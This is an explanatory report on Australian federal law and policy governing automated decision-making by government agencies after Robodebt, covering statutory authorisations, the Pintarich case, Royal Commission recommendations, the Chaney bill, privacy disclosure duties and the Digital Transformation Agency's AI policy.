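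### Acts that let a computer decide

A provision like section 6A is a statutory authorisation, which lets a computer make a decision that an Act gives to an official. Agencies can automate ordinary office work, such as sorting a minister's letters, without one. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts the government's bills, says in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that agencies need express authority when a computer will make a decision under an Act.

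*Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, counted "46 instances of primary legislation" containing provisions that allow automated decisions. Primary legislation means Acts, so the figure most likely refers to 46 Acts. The number of separate provisions is probably higher, since one Act can contain several and some regulations also allow automated decisions.

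Parliament passed these provisions one at a time over more than two decades, and they are inconsistent. Many refer to a "computer program", and others use phrases such as "electronic means". Some cover only particular decisions, while others cover everything an official does under the Act, including steps such as investigating a matter. Older provisions often do little more than authorise automation, but recent ones tend to add safeguards. For example, a 2024 law on text message sender names requires the head of the communications regulator to publish which decisions the regulator has automated.

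OPC's guidance, last updated in March 2026, describes how the government now drafts these provisions. An agency must consult the Attorney-General's Department before it asks OPC to draft one. The provision has to define what the computer may do and identify, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible for the result, usually the minister or the head of the agency. The bill typically provides that the computer's decision counts as that person's. OPC also expects transparency requirements and safeguards, but the guidance leaves their content to the Attorney-General's Department and is not a statement of official policy.

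Nominating a responsible person gives courts and tribunals someone to hold to account, but it does not provide human review, because a departmental secretary can be treated in law as having made thousands of decisions a week without seeing any of them.

### *Pintarich* and decisions that nobody made

Without an authorisation, a computer's output may not be a decision in law. The leading case is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, which three judges of the Federal Court decided in 2018. Pintarich owed income tax and a large amount of interest. In December 2014 a tax officer entered details into a system that generated standard letters, and it produced one telling Pintarich that he could settle the account, including interest, by paying about $839,000 before the end of January. He paid on time. The ATO then pursued him for more interest, arguing that no official had decided to waive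 it.

Two of the judges agreed with the ATO. In their view, a decision ordinarily requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter looked like such an expression, but the officer had not considered whether to waive the interest or checked the letter's wording. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to automation, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter because its contents differed from what an official had in mind.

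Under the majority's approach, a person who receives a computer-generated letter that doesn't record a decision may be unable to rely on it, as happened to Pintarich. They may also have nothing to appeal against, because courts and tribunals generally review decisions. The judges in *Hangan*, the 1982 case that Amato's lawyers cited, had a similar concern about welfare debts arising without anyone deciding that they existed.

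Statutory authorisation removes most of this difficulty by treating the computer's output as an official's decision, but it may not help when the law requires a state of mind. Whoever issues a welfare debt notice must first form an opinion that the debt exists, as the High Court explained in June 2026 when it dismissed Chaplin's appeal from the Full Federal Court. Section 6A treats a computer's decision as the secretary's, but it is less clear that the section also treats the secretary as having formed the opinion. The drafters of the 2026 disability insurance bill appear to have anticipated this problem, since they defined the determinations a computer could make to include forming a state of mind, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

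### Why discretion is the hard case

A program can easily check whether an applicant is over 18. Discretionary decisions are harder to automate because the law leaves a judgement or choice to the official. OPC's examples include whether a person is "fit and proper", has made reasonable efforts, or should receive a licence. Officials can follow a policy on such decisions, but they must be willing to depart from it when the facts call for that. A program that always applies the same criteria may unlawfully restrict, or "fetter", the discretion. The Senate committees that scrutinise bills look for this risk, and OPC tells agencies to get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they propose automating such decisions.

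Robodebt's recovery fee is an example of this problem. Under the Act, the fee depended on whether a person had a reasonable excuse for failing to provide information, but the OCI usually added it automatically. Someone whose letters had gone to an old address might have had a good excuse, but the program had no means of taking it into account.

Machine learning could take more circumstances into account than a fixed rule can. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment available for charitable purposes, where a system might compare a new application with earlier ones to infer whether it qualifies. Such a system could also reproduce biases in the earlier decisions, and even its programmers might be unable to explain a particular result. An applicant who cannot find out why the system rejected them will struggle to show that it overlooked something.

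More automation could also help in complicated areas of law. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council found that frequent amendments, high staff turnover and limited training made mistakes by officials likely. A well-designed program applies the current rules consistently, regardless of whether an officer dislikes the applicant. One compromise is to have the program settle the factual parts of a discretionary decision and leave the judgement to an official.

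For particularly sensitive decisions, the department's paper also offers the option of letting a computer make only decisions that favour the applicant and sending the rest to an official. Under this option, software could close a welfare debt case but not raise a debt. The tool that DHS introduced in 2018 to close unpromising cases worked in roughly this way. The paper warns that referral could add cost and delay without helping anyone when the law leaves no discretion and an official would reach the same result. That is true of arithmetic, but a decision without discretion can still rest on the wrong facts. Ms H's debt involved a fixed formula, but an officer who opened her file could have seen that she had left the job.

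### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission strongly criticised the piecemeal state of the law and made two recommendations about it. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government "should consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. It added three conditions for agencies that automate decisions:

- People affected by the decisions should have a clear path to seek review.
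- Departmental websites should disclose the automation and explain in plain language how it works.
- Agencies should make business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

Recommendation 17.2 was that the government should consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The audits would cover the systems' technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use.

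In November 2023, the government accepted both recommendations in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). For some others it used the weaker phrase "accepts in principle", which meant that it might pursue the aim by other means or needed to think further.

Both recommendations asked the government only to "consider" reform, so accepting them in full did not commit it to carrying out that reform. It could fulfil 17.2 by considering an audit body and deciding not to create one. The three conditions in 17.1 had no such qualification, but the government promised only to include review rights and transparency when it considered new laws. It referred to "independent scrutiny" without promising to publish business rules. Elsewhere in the same document, it went further and said it had committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework.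 It also promised "appropriate oversight" of automation, whatever it decided about a new body.

### The consultation of 2024 and 2025

The Attorney-General's Department took charge of the framework and opened a public consultation on 13 November 2024, a year after the government's response. Existing authorisations were to remain in force in the meantime. The department postponed recommendation 17.2 so that its work on the framework could inform the decision about an audit body.

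Its paper accepted that appeals and complaints can come too late, as Robodebt had shown that a great deal of harm can occur before a tribunal or court stops an unlawful practice. The paper therefore suggested safeguards at several stages, an approach proposed by the legal academics Yee-Fui Ng and Stephen Gray. An agency might have to assess a system's risks before launching it, then audit it and keep it up to date with the law while it was running. For individual decisions, the options included telling people that a computer had been involved, referring unusual cases to an official, and letting officials replace a wrong decision with their own.

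A harder question was how much computer involvement should trigger these safeguards. In one arrangement the department described, a computer recommends a decision and an official signs it off with little or no analysis. Courts generally treat the sign-off as the decision and the computer's work as a step towards it. If the new rules covered only decisions made entirely by computers, an agency could avoid them by having an official approve each result. Such rules would probably not have covered the final decision in Amato's case, because a compliance officer made it. The department acknowledged that some automated steps influence decisions so much that the same safeguards may be appropriate.

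The department was more cautious about publishing business rules. It said that fraudsters might use them to design false claims, that publication might expose trade secrets or weaken cyber security, and that most people could not read the code anyway. It suggested publishing a plain summary of the rules or case studies instead. The fraud argument has some force for the minimum discrepancy that led DHS to open a case, since people could have kept their undeclared income just below it. It has little force for averaging, because knowing the formula would not have helped anyone hide wages that an employer had already reported. Knowing it would, however, have shown honest recipients why they needed to find their old payslips.

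The consultation closed on 15 January 2025. The Attorney-General's Department received 41 public submissions and 20 survey responses, held eight roundtables and three smaller discussions, and published the results that August in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Participants wanted agencies to tell people when a computer had been involved in a decision and to what extent, to give reasons people could understand, and to let officials step in at several stages. Most themes matched the options in the consultation paper, although participants thought agencies should be exempt from the safeguards only in exceptional circumstances, such as those involving national security, law enforcement or protecting someone from harm.

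The survey had only 20 respondents, too few to represent public opinion. Eighteen thought it very important to be able to ask for a review of an automated decision, and half wanted stricter rules for computers than for people. Eleven thought agencies should be able to adapt the rules to their own needs, and seven wanted the same rules everywhere. That split complicates the case for a single framework, although consistency across government was a leading theme of the submissions and meetings.

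### Poor disclosure and the commitment of July 2026

The department's summary set no date for legislation. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy and freedom of information regulator, reported on how openly agencies were using their existing powers to automate decisions. It had checked the websites of 23 agencies with such powers. iTnews reported that only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and nine others mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any. None had published a policy or guidelines on automating decisions.

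Some of the 23 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency can be authorised to automate decisions without doing so. Journalists have sometimes overlooked this and described all 23 as using automated decision-making. The result is still discouraging, because freedom of information law already required most agencies to publish the information they use to make decisions affecting the public. The OAIC recommended that every authorised agency disclose its authority, the kinds of automation it uses and the decisions involved, with examples.

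In July 2026 the government named a framework for automated decisions as one of its five AI safety priorities and chose the Attorney-General to lead it. The announcement largely repeated a 2023 commitment, and the Attorney-General's Department had been working on the framework since 2024. Parliament was then considering the disability bill, which would extend automation to evaluative judgements before any general safeguards existed.

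### The Chaney bill

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026, on 7 September 2026. Monique Ryan, another independent, seconded it. Chaney had set out the policy that March in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney 2026), after consulting lawyers, advocates and her constituents. A website that tracks Parliament has a machine-written summary of the bill's main provisions (OPAX 2026).

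The bill would apply to significant automated administrative action by federal government bodies. It would regulate automation that other Acts authorise, without creating a new power to automate. Chaney's policy paper covers simple rule-based programs as well as artificial intelligence, and decisions that a computer "materially" influences as well as those it makes alone. Including rule-based programs matters because automated decision-making is older than AI, as the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, part of a Senate committee's work on AI, points out. The government's mandatory policy on AI in its agencies would not have covered Robodebt, which used fixed rules.

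The bill would prohibit unlawful automation and, with specified exceptions, prevent computers from making discretionary judgements. This default is stricter than the guidance from OPC, which tells agencies to seek advice before automating such judgements but does not rule it out. The bill's effect would depend largely on how widely Parliament drew the exceptions.

Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating any action the bill covers. In the policy paper, Chaney suggests treating a system as high-risk if it significantly affects a person's rights, involves great complexity or has very little human oversight. Cancelling a Centrelink payment is one of her examples. She would rule out some uses altogether, such as those likely to be unlawful.

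Agencies would have to keep humans accountable for automated decisions, and for high-risk uses someone would have to be able to override the computer. The policy paper goes a little further and proposes requiring a person to check each high-risk decision and allowing them to change it. The difference could be important because an official who can override a result, but has no duty to look at it, might never learn that it is wrong.

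People affected by an automated decision would be told about the automation and given a meaningful explanation. Chaney's paper describes this explanation as reasons in plain English, with a technical explanation for anyone who asks. She accepts that some AI tools may be unable to provide an explanation and suggests that using them for such decisions may be unlawful.

The bill would also preserve ways to review decisions. For high-risk uses, the policy paper proposes a quick review within the agency, then an external review by a tribunal that could make the decision itself. The tribunal's power responds to the new aged care and disability systems, in which, according to Chaney, a reviewer can only put new information through the same program.

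Finally, the bill would create a public register of automated systems and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman powers to review and audit them. Chaney proposed these powers in response to the Royal Commission's recommendation 17.2, which offered expanding an existing body as an alternative to creating a new one.

### The government's response and the objections

The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards, according to a news article summarised in Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). A spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said the department was still consulting to make sure its framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable". Chaney questioned why reform was taking so long when public consultation had ended almost 20 months earlier.

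A general law would need care because it would have to work with dozens of existing authorisations, from routine business registrations to disability support, and with technology that is changing quickly. But delay is also a problem, because agencies can go on using their existing powers and Parliament keeps adding new ones. Given the announcements of 2023 and July 2026, *No more Robodebt*, an article in the doctors' magazine The Medical Republic, overstated the case when it reported that the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards. Chaney complained more narrowly, and accurately, that the government had accepted both recommendations without implementing them.

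Supporters included the Council on the Ageing and the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, which both wanted people to be able to have a human review an automated decision. Chaney also cited a survey of 761 people in her electorate, Curtin. More than 80 per cent were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80 per cent wanted mandatory rules in legislation. The respondents came from one electorate and chose to answer their MP's survey, so the figures cannot be applied to the whole country.

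Objections to Chaney's approach appear in the government's 2024 paper and in her own. Requiring staff to check or reconsider decisions costs money and slows payments that people may need quickly. One constituent feared that appeals would clog the system, and Chaney acknowledged that a large number of reviews could burden agencies. She therefore suggested that low-risk decisions might not need special review rights. Publishing details of how each system works was less popular than her other proposals, though just under 65 per cent of those surveyed supported it. Chaney would allow exceptions for commercially confidential systems and for algorithms that people could exploit, but wanted as few as possible.

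Concentrating the safeguards on significant and high-risk decisions saves money, but Carney objects that an agency might well have classified income apportionment as low-risk. An agency that wants to launch a system quickly also has a reason to understate the risk. The Ombudsman's power to audit systems would provide some protection against that, if the office had enough staff and was willing to use it.

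The bill would likely have a mixed effect on a scheme like Robodebt. Under a duty to notify people, recipients would have learned that a computer had calculated their debts, and a power to override the result would have given officers more authority than they had in Amato's case. A risk assessment would have depended on the honesty of DHS, which had gone ahead despite the results of its own 2014 comparison. Rules on automation would also not clearly have covered the first year of the scheme, when staff averaged incomes by hand.

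### The duty to disclose automated decisions from 10 December 2026

One general reform has become law, the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, which requires organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* explains that the duty is in Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9, which are part of the Privacy Act's main rules on handling personal information.

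The duty applies when three conditions are met:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to affect a person's rights or interests significantly.
3. The program uses personal information about that person.

The privacy policy must then list the kinds of personal information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved. It must distinguish decisions the program makes alone from those it only contributes to. The duty covers both favourable and unfavourable decisions. The law firm Hamilton Locke stresses in *Transparency in automated decision-making* that the duty is not limited to generative AI or to fully automated decisions.

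The new duty binds federal agencies, including Services Australia and the ATO, in the same way as it binds companies covered by the Privacy Act. State agencies are generally outside the Act, and the main intelligence agencies are exempt. For federal agencies, the duty adds to the publication rules in freedom of information law that the OAIC found many of them were following poorly.

If this duty had existed in 2016, it would have applied to Robodebt, including the later cases in which an officer made the final decision using the system's figures. DHS would have had to disclose that a program used employment income to make or inform decisions about welfare debts. It would not have had to disclose the averaging, because the duty requires a list of the kinds of information and decisions involved, not an explanation of how the program uses the information to reach a decision. The government also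 did not expect privacy policies to reveal confidential details of systems that detect wrongdoing, which could include welfare compliance checks.

People cannot learn from a general statement in a privacy policy whether a computer has decided their own case. LSJ reported that the law society in New South Wales suggested organisations should also alert affected people promptly and in simple language when they use automation for significant decisions, and tell them whether they can seek a review and by when. In 2023 the government agreed to give individuals a right to request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made, but it left that right out of the 2024 Act and postponed it to later privacy reforms.

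The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), published on 18 May, asked for views on how to apply the duty. Submissions closed on 15 June, and the OAIC was due to publish guidance by September, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making*. The OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) followed on 30 September, about ten weeks before the duty was to begin.

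Some groups used the consultation to raise problems that disclosure cannot solve. People with Disability Australia's *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026) repeated the organisation's warning that automating disability decisions without human oversight, or a chance to challenge the outcome, risked errors and harm like those of Robodebt. The privacy duty offers neither protection, though it may help journalists and advocates find systems worth investigating.

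### The 2026 bill on tribunal reviews

Recommendation 17.1 also called for a clear path to review. Most people who dispute a Centrelink decision can ask for an internal review and then apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the AAT in October 2024. The government introduced the Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026 to help the tribunal deal with a growing backlog.

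In his speech of 18 August, *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, opposition MP Andrew Wallace said the tribunal had a backlog of more than 131,000 cases at the end of May, about twice as many as five years earlier (Wallace 2026). It was finishing only 43 per cent of applications within 12 months. Someone disputing an automated welfare debt may therefore have a clear right to review but wait a long time for it.

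None of the measures Wallace listed deals specifically with automated decisions. Many concern migration cases, including new identity checks and a power for tribunal members to give their reasons orally. Members would still have to provide written reasons in social security, aged care and disability insurance cases. That exception helps people affected by automation in those areas. If the tribunal publishes a written explanation of why a debt was wrong, other applicants and advocates can use it much more easily than an oral one.

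A change to the powers of registrars, the tribunal's administrative officers, could affect welfare applicants more. It would let the tribunal's president authorise registrars to dismiss applications that had no reasonable prospects of success. Taylor (2026) reported in *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill* that the council, which represents the legal profession, told a Senate committee that tribunal members should make that judgement. If Parliament kept the power, the council wanted to limit it to experienced registrars with legal qualifications and give applicants a right to be heard first. Wallace supported the change and pointed out that more than nine in ten registrars had qualifications in law, dispute resolution or both.

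The council's concern is relevant to schemes like Robodebt because an unlawful practice can look well established until someone successfully challenges it. Some tribunal members accepted averaged debts in 2016 and 2017. A registrar who shared their view might have dismissed an applicant's argument as hopeless before a member such as Carney could consider it. The risk would be greatest for people without lawyers, who may not know which argument to make.

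In its *ASRC Submission Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* (2026), the Asylum Seeker Resource Centre objected that the bill would create significant and unnecessary barriers for people seeking protection visas. Many already face strict deadlines, an unfamiliar legal system and a shortage of legal help, often in a language they do not speak well. The objections concern migration cases, but they show how a legal right of review can be difficult to use.

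### Progress on the two recommendations

The table divides 17.1 into its separate parts. It shows the position in September 2026, apart from the privacy duty that begins in December.

| Recommendation | Action since 2023 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1: Consider a consistent legal framework | Government accepted it, consulted in 2024–25 and renewed its commitment in July 2026 | Government still consulting; Chaney's bill before Parliament |
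| 17.1: Clear path to review | General review rights continue; a 2026 bill would change tribunal procedures | No general rule specific to automated decisions |
| 17.1: Plain-language information on websites | Parliament passed the privacy-policy duty; the OAIC found that only four of 23 authorised agencies disclosed their use | Partly addressed from 10 December 2026; no general duty to explain how a system works |
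| 17.1: Business rules and algorithms open to experts | Attorney-General's Department consulted on publication and its risks | No general duty to publish them |
| 17.2: Consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Government accepted it and linked its decision to the wider framework | No dedicated body; Chaney's bill would give the role to the Ombudsman |

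## Federal policy on how agencies may use AI

An administrative policy supplied the main rules on how federal agencies could use AI while the government was still consulting on a legal framework for automated decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets technology policy for the federal government, issued the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government in 2024 and expanded it in December 2025. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, a study of how agencies had applied the first version, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) knew of no other mandatory federal document specifically about AI in the public sector.

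### Versions, coverage and enforcement

The first version of the policy took effect on 1 September 2024 and imposed two duties on agencies. They had to appoint an official accountable for the policy and, as iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI* reported, publish a statement about their approach to AI by the end of February 2025. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials*, the official was not responsible for the agency's individual uses of AI. An agency could therefore comply without anyone assessing a particular system.

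Version 2.0 replaced it on 15 December 2025. The APS Academy's page for public servants, *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, still listed that version in August 2026.

According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025), the policy binds all "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which are departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government. They include DSS and Services Australia. Government bodies with a separate legal identity are only encouraged to follow it. The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community are exempt, although they may adopt parts of it. The intelligence exemption covers spy agencies and the intelligence work of bodies with wider roles, such as the Australian Federal Police and the Department of Home Affairs.

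Neither version sets a penalty for agencies that do not comply. Weatherall and colleagues also thought a court would be unlikely to enforce the policy, because judges are traditionally reluctant to grant remedies for breaches of policy rather than of legislation. A person with an unlawful debt could still challenge it under the Social Security Act, but would probably gain nothing by proving that the agency had skipped an AI assessment.

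### Accountable officials, public statements and registers

Each agency must have one or more accountable officials, who are responsible for carrying out the policy and dealing with the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). Version 2.0 added an accountable owner for each use of AI within the policy's scope. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* requires the owner to ensure that the agency assesses and monitors the system, and updates the assessment when something important changes. Agencies can split either role among several people, which may suit a system that involves both technology and policy staff but could make it harder to establish who was responsible for a bad decision.

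Agencies must also publish a transparency statement and review it at least once a year. In it, they must explain why they use AI, in what ways they use it and how they protect the public. They must also identify uses where, without human review, people deal directly with AI or are significantly affected by it. The statement is a general overview, and agencies do not have to name individual systems.

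Agencies record more detailed information in an internal register, including each in-scope use's purpose, owner, type of technology and level of risk before and after safeguards. *Strategy and oversight*, from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), requires agencies to create the register by 15 December 2026 and then send it to the DTA every six months. They do not have to publish it.

The same deadline applies to mandatory staff training, a process for handling AI incidents, and ways for staff and the public to report safety concerns. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* only "strongly recommended" that agencies apply its more detailed technical standard.

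### Impact assessments and higher-risk uses

An agency must carry out an impact assessment if a use of AI meets any of five criteria in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*:

1. Its use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm.
2. It will materially influence administrative decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment.
3. The public may deal directly with it, or it may significantly affect them, without human review.
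4. Its design involves personal, sensitive or security classified information.
5. The DTA has declared it an elevated risk.

Early experiments are exempt if they do not commit the agency to going ahead, risk harming anyone or create privacy or security risks.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires agencies to begin assessing new uses of AI by 15 December 2026 and to deal with existing uses by 30 April 2027. Agencies must start each assessment at the design stage, then finish it and apply any agreed safeguards before putting the system into use.

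An agency can assess a proposed AI system with the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) form or an equivalent process of its own. According to the DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), an officer first rates the likelihood and consequences of eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to people. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. If every risk is low, a second officer can approve the system without a full assessment. Otherwise the agency must complete the full assessment, change its plans until the risks are low, or abandon the idea.

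None of the eight categories deals specifically with decisions that are unlawful or inaccurate. An early question covers the legal authority to automate a decision, but most of the questions about data, legal advice and people's ability to challenge a decision come in the full assessment. An officer who wrongly rates every risk as low can therefore skip those questions. The guidance does tell officers to choose the higher rating if they are uncertain or disagree.

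For a high-risk use, the agency must put a board or senior executive in charge, notify the DTA when it decides to go ahead, and review the system at least every 12 months. For a medium-risk use, it only has to consider whether a board or senior executive should oversee the system. The DTA has no veto. According to its accountability standard, notification "is not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case", but helps the government keep track of risky systems and develop safeguards.

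### Human oversight and challenges to decisions

The policy does not generally require a person to make or check a decision. An agency may use AI without human review, but that use falls within the policy's scope and the agency must disclose it. Under one of the policy's principles, officers need to be able to explain, justify and take responsibility for decisions they make with AI.

The assessment guidance is more specific, but mostly lists matters for agencies to consider, including whether the decision-maker can override the system, what information that person needs to oversee it, and how to leave the final judgement to them "where appropriate". It also suggests ways to discourage staff from accepting a computer's answer too readily, such as presenting several options instead of one, and recommends training staff to recognise when to reject a result.

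The policy does not define human review. An agency could claim that a system like the one used in Amato's case included human review because an officer raised her debt, even though DHS's instructions left that officer little choice. The agency would still have to do an assessment, because the system materially influenced the decision.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability* states that agencies "should" notify people when AI has materially influenced an administrative action with a legal or significant effect on them. This includes decisions an official made on an AI system's recommendation. The notice should explain how to seek a review. People should have a timely opportunity to challenge the action, and an agency's use of AI should not reduce their ordinary review rights. Someone at the agency should be able to answer a court's or tribunal's questions about what the system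 did.

This guidance explains existing law and does not create a new right of appeal. The mandatory channel for reporting AI safety concerns is not a substitute for such a right, because an agency can accept a report without reconsidering anyone's case.

### The Ombudsman's guide and systems that do not use AI

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide *Automated Decision Making* (2025) applies to software that automates any part of an administrative decision, from programs that calculate payments by formula to machine learning. It also covers programs that gather facts by matching data, as Robodebt did. The Ombudsman's office updated the guide with the privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department, and OPC was still referring agencies to it in March 2026.

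Much of the guide's advice relates directly to what went wrong in Robodebt. Legislation should authorise every business rule, and the guide suggests recording the relevant section of the Act beside each one. Agencies should avoid automating discretionary decisions until they have independent external legal advice. They should also identify information that may be unreliable and have the system request an update before a person or program makes a decision. If a person's silence could lead to an adverse decision, the agency must explain that clearly and offer help by telephone or another offline channel. On this point, the guide cites Glenn's 2017 report on Robodebt. Agencies should also be ready to find and correct errors without waiting for complaints.

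The guide is advisory. An earlier edition had existed since 2007, so DHS had official guidance on automated decisions when it designed Robodebt.

The DTA's policy is mandatory but would probably not have covered Robodebt. It uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, under which a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Robodebt's software calculated income using an averaging formula that officials had given it. Any inference about what a person earned each fortnight was made by the people who chose that formula. The DTA's register also lists only four types of technology (generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision), and a fixed formula fits none of them.

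The policy's coverage is therefore uneven. An agency must assess a machine learning system that decides which possible debts staff look at first, because the system uses personal information, but it need not assess a fixed formula that raises those debts without any staff involvement. The disclosure recommendations in the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, by contrast, cover everything from simple calculators to machine learning.

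### The 2015 averaging proposal under today's policy

DHS would therefore have had a simple reason not to apply today's policy to its 2015 proposal. The table shows what might have happened if DHS had treated the scheme as AI anyway, perhaps because it used machine learning to choose cases.

| Step | Application to the 2015 proposal | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | The scheme used a fixed formula | Policy does not apply; the remaining rows assume that it does |
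| Scope criteria | The scheme could harm people, used their personal information and raised debts without human review | DHS must do an assessment |
| Authority to automate | Section 6A already let computers make social security decisions | Would not stop it |
| Initial risk rating | DHS planned to review more than 866,000 discrepancies | An honest rating would lead to a full assessment |
| Data and testing | Yearly totals could not show fortnightly earnings, and DHS's own 2014 comparison had gone badly | Could stop it |
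| Legal questions | DSS lawyers had advised against averaging | Could stop it, if DHS obtained and followed the advice |
| Board or senior executive | DHS would choose who oversaw the scheme | Could stop it, but with no outside decision-maker |
| Register and notice to the DTA | DHS would report a high-risk use | Would only record it |
| Transparency statement | DHS would describe its use of AI in general terms | Would only record it |
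| Yearly review | The first would be due about July 2017, a year after the online launch | Too late to prevent the first debts |

The full assessment would have been the best chance to stop the scheme. Officials would have had to explain why yearly tax data was suitable for calculating fortnightly income. The guidance also recommends setting measurable standards and testing the system against them. The results of DHS's 2014 comparison would have been hard to reconcile with any reasonable standard of accuracy. A separate question about alternatives to AI would have led officials to the obvious one, obtaining people's pay records.

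The form's legal questions are weaker than they look. The form asks whether the agency has sought or obtained legal advice, but the guidance warns officers to summarise only the subject, because including the advice itself could waive legal privilege. DHS could have reported having advice on social security law without revealing that the advice was unfavourable. The newer budget rules would be harder to satisfy, because a department now has to tell Cabinet whether its proposal needs legislation to be lawful.

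Following the Ombudsman's guide might have exposed the problem sooner. If DHS staff had noted beside the averaging rule that they were relying on section 1068-G8 of the Social Security Act, a lawyer who checked that section could have seen that they had misread it.

These steps would all still have depended on officials in the department that wanted the scheme. The people who removed mention of averaging from the Cabinet documents could have given equally misleading answers on an assessment form. But a named officer would have had to approve those answers, making it harder to claim later that nobody had considered whether the data was good enough.

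### Services Australia's uses of automation and machine learning

Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, has much to gain from automation. Its *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025) reports about 10 million customer interactions a week, 90 per cent of them digital. The agency wants computers to do predictable, repetitive work so that staff can spend more time with people who have complex needs. iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use* reported that the agency was also expanding into predictive analytics, machine learning and generative AI.

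In October 2025 the agency had to explain two kinds of machine learning trial to a Senate committee after journalists reported on them. A spokesperson told Information Age for its article *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* that one pilot ranked potential debts by priority so that staff could review and act on them. Customers did not use the system.

The other kind concerned fraud. According to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*, one trial looked for signs that someone had stolen a customer's identity, so that Centrelink could stop the thief from redirecting the customer's payments. Information Age's *Centrelink defends AI pilots* reported that a second trial predicted which disaster relief claims might be fraudulent, and staff checked those claims before payment. David Hazlehurst, the agency's chief executive, denied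 any intention to keep the work secret and said it was "a long, long way" from ready to deploy.

On this account, the debt tool is more like Centrelink's data matching before 2015 than like Robodebt, because the computer chooses files and staff decide what to do with them. How well this protects people depends on whether staff obtain evidence such as payslips or simply accept the potential debt. A badly designed model could also lead staff to check one group of recipients disproportionately often, even if they handled each case correctly.

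The day after the hearing, Services Australia published its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* (2025). The statement covers automation as well as AI, which is more than the DTA's policy requires and could help people find out about systems that use fixed rules. It names the general manager for telecommunication modernisation, automation and architecture as the accountable official, with oversight of high-risk uses. A May 2026 version commits the agency to "human-centric", fair and legal use of automation and AI.

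Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use*, a separate web page, states that the agency's AI trials do not use systems with live customer data. This appears to conflict with the disaster relief pilot, in which staff checked claims before payment. The pilot may have ended before the agency wrote the page, or the page may refer to different trials.

### Evidence on whether agencies comply

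Weatherall and colleagues examined compliance with the first version of the policy. In August 2025, six months after the deadline, they began searching the web and agencies' own sites for transparency statements. There was no public list of the statements or of the agencies that had to publish one. In November the DTA gave the researchers a list of 92 bodies. They understood these to be the bodies the DTA considered bound by the policy and fully compliant, but the list included a preventive health agency that had closed in 2014.

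The researchers eventually collected 110 statements, some of them voluntary. They found none for another 30 bodies that the policy might cover. There were probably fewer than 30 breaches, because the 30 include corporate bodies such as the Reserve Bank, which the policy only encourages to take part.

One researcher read all 110 statements and found many of them uninformative:

| Finding | Statements (of 110) |
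|---|---|
| Agency said it did not use AI | 14 |
| Impossible to tell whether the agency used AI | 5 |
| No mention of an accountable official being in place | 11, of which 8 came from agencies using AI |
| Official mentioned, but without a role or contact details | 7 |
| Repeated or paraphrased the DTA's wording on human review | 19 |
| Nothing on human oversight | 14, of which 7 came from agencies using AI |

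The 19 statements that copied the DTA's wording may have complied with the rules. The Treasury, for example, stated that it did not use AI in ways the public might directly interact with, or that might significantly affect them, without human intervention. A reader cannot tell whether the Treasury has no such systems or has them and makes staff check the results. The researchers blamed the DTA's standard for combining separate questions, and recommended that agencies report separately on public interaction, significant effects and decisions without human involvement. IP Australia, which registers trade marks, more usefully described a fully automated checking tool that the public could use.

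The study tested what agencies published, so it cannot show how well they supervised their systems. An agency might have careful internal checks despite a poor statement, or fail to follow a good one. Agencies also report on their own compliance. The Department of Social Services, for instance, publishes a table of its progress on each mandatory requirement and rates its transparency statement as compliant.

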